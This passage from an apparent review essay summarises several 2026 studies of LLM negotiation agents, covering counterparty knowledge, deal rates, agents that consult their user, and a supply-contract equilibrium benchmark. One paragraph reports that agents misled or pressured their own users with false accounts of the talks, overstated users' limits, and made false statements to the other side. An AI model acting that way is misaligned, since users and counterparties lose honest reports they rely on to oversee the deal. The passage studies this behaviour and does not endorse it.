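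The sceptics' strong claim about LLMs also covered negotiation. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether LLMs can use knowledge of the other side's priorities. Two copies of Qwen3-235B played the buyer and seller of a car and negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. Each had a private weighted-sum utility function. Depending on the condition, neither, one or both also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. There were 100 negotiations per condition, and utility ran from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal contract):

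| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it is safer to conclude that the information didn't help the seller than that it hurt them.

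By the middle of the talks, the LLMs' written reasoning had usually correctly identified the other side's main priorities. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When buyer and seller preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their way in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got almost the same price as those who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

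Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents write down what they would give and what they wanted in return before every offer. This didn't bring informed pairs closer to the best available contracts, and their failures to agree rose from 13% to 20%. Ruth and Clara's trade needs the same kind of exchange, but each offer also has to build on the last one, which a template for single offers doesn't ensure. Deals did come closer to the best available when both sides had information.

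Stronger models may make better use of what they know. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 LLMs each negotiated prices 1,800 times against a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. All but GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but they differed in how much they won. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro agreed most often, in 99.9% of cases, and captured 52% of the gap between the two reservation prices, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%.

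The researchers also told some LLMs the opponent's true reservation price, urgency and bargaining style. This closed the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-optimal strategy, but hardly helped GPT-4o-mini. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 only the correct probabilities for these facts closed 1% of the gap. A negotiator who knows the other side's limit can easily push the price towards it. But when price is the only issue, the parties can't trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another, so these results don't show that the same LLMs would find an agreement like Ruth and Clara's.

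### Consulting the user during the talks

Most tests give an agent written instructions and leave it alone, but Ruth would probably want to hear how the talks were going. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) compared agents that had their user's preferences in writing with agents that had to ask a user, who also approved the final deal. The study covered 11,200 negotiations, using eight LLMs and seven games. LLMs played the users as well as the agents on both sides.

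Agents with a user to consult won 13.7% more on average. Talking with the user before the negotiation accounted for about half of this gain. The gain disappeared when the user replied only with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you". The largest gains came in games about a single price or sum of money, where whatever one side wins, the other loses. Consulting a user brought no significant gain in the two games that most reward trading across issues, one about dividing camping supplies and the other about dividing books, hats and balls. Agents that consulted a user mostly bargained harder, with more extreme first offers and smaller concessions.

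They also behaved worse. The share of agents that presented a user's flexible wish as a fixed limit rose from 2.9% to 17.4%. In 14.3% of negotiations, the agent misled or pressured its own user, for instance by reporting that a seller would not lower the price when the seller had not said so. This rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. False or improper statements to the other side roughly doubled, to 5.5%. This behaviour did not increase payouts, and much of it occurred even with the passive user. The exact rates are uncertain because another LLM counted the cases, but a patient who relies on an agent's account of the talks would need a way to check it.

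### Supply contracts and a known equilibrium

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a problem with a known solution. A buyer and a seller negotiate the quantity and total price of an order, and only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. LLMs played both sides in all 9,840 negotiations. In the main 2,160, each of nine LLMs bargained with a copy of itself:

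| | LLMs | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Reached agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Rounds of offers | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible profit, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible profit, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The last row depends on a penalty for delay that the researchers chose. With a penalty of 10% per round, for example, a deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value. LLMs exchange offers in seconds, so the delay might matter little in practice. The contracts were close to the best possible, which counts against the strong claim, at least for a problem with two terms and explicit profit formulas. Reliability depended on the model. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

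How the two sides split the profit depended on which company made the LLM. Buyers received 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. How patient the researchers told each side to be mattered even more, explaining 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. If Ruth and her insurer each sent an LLM to negotiate her home care, the hours she got could depend on whose model she used and how patient someone had told it to be.
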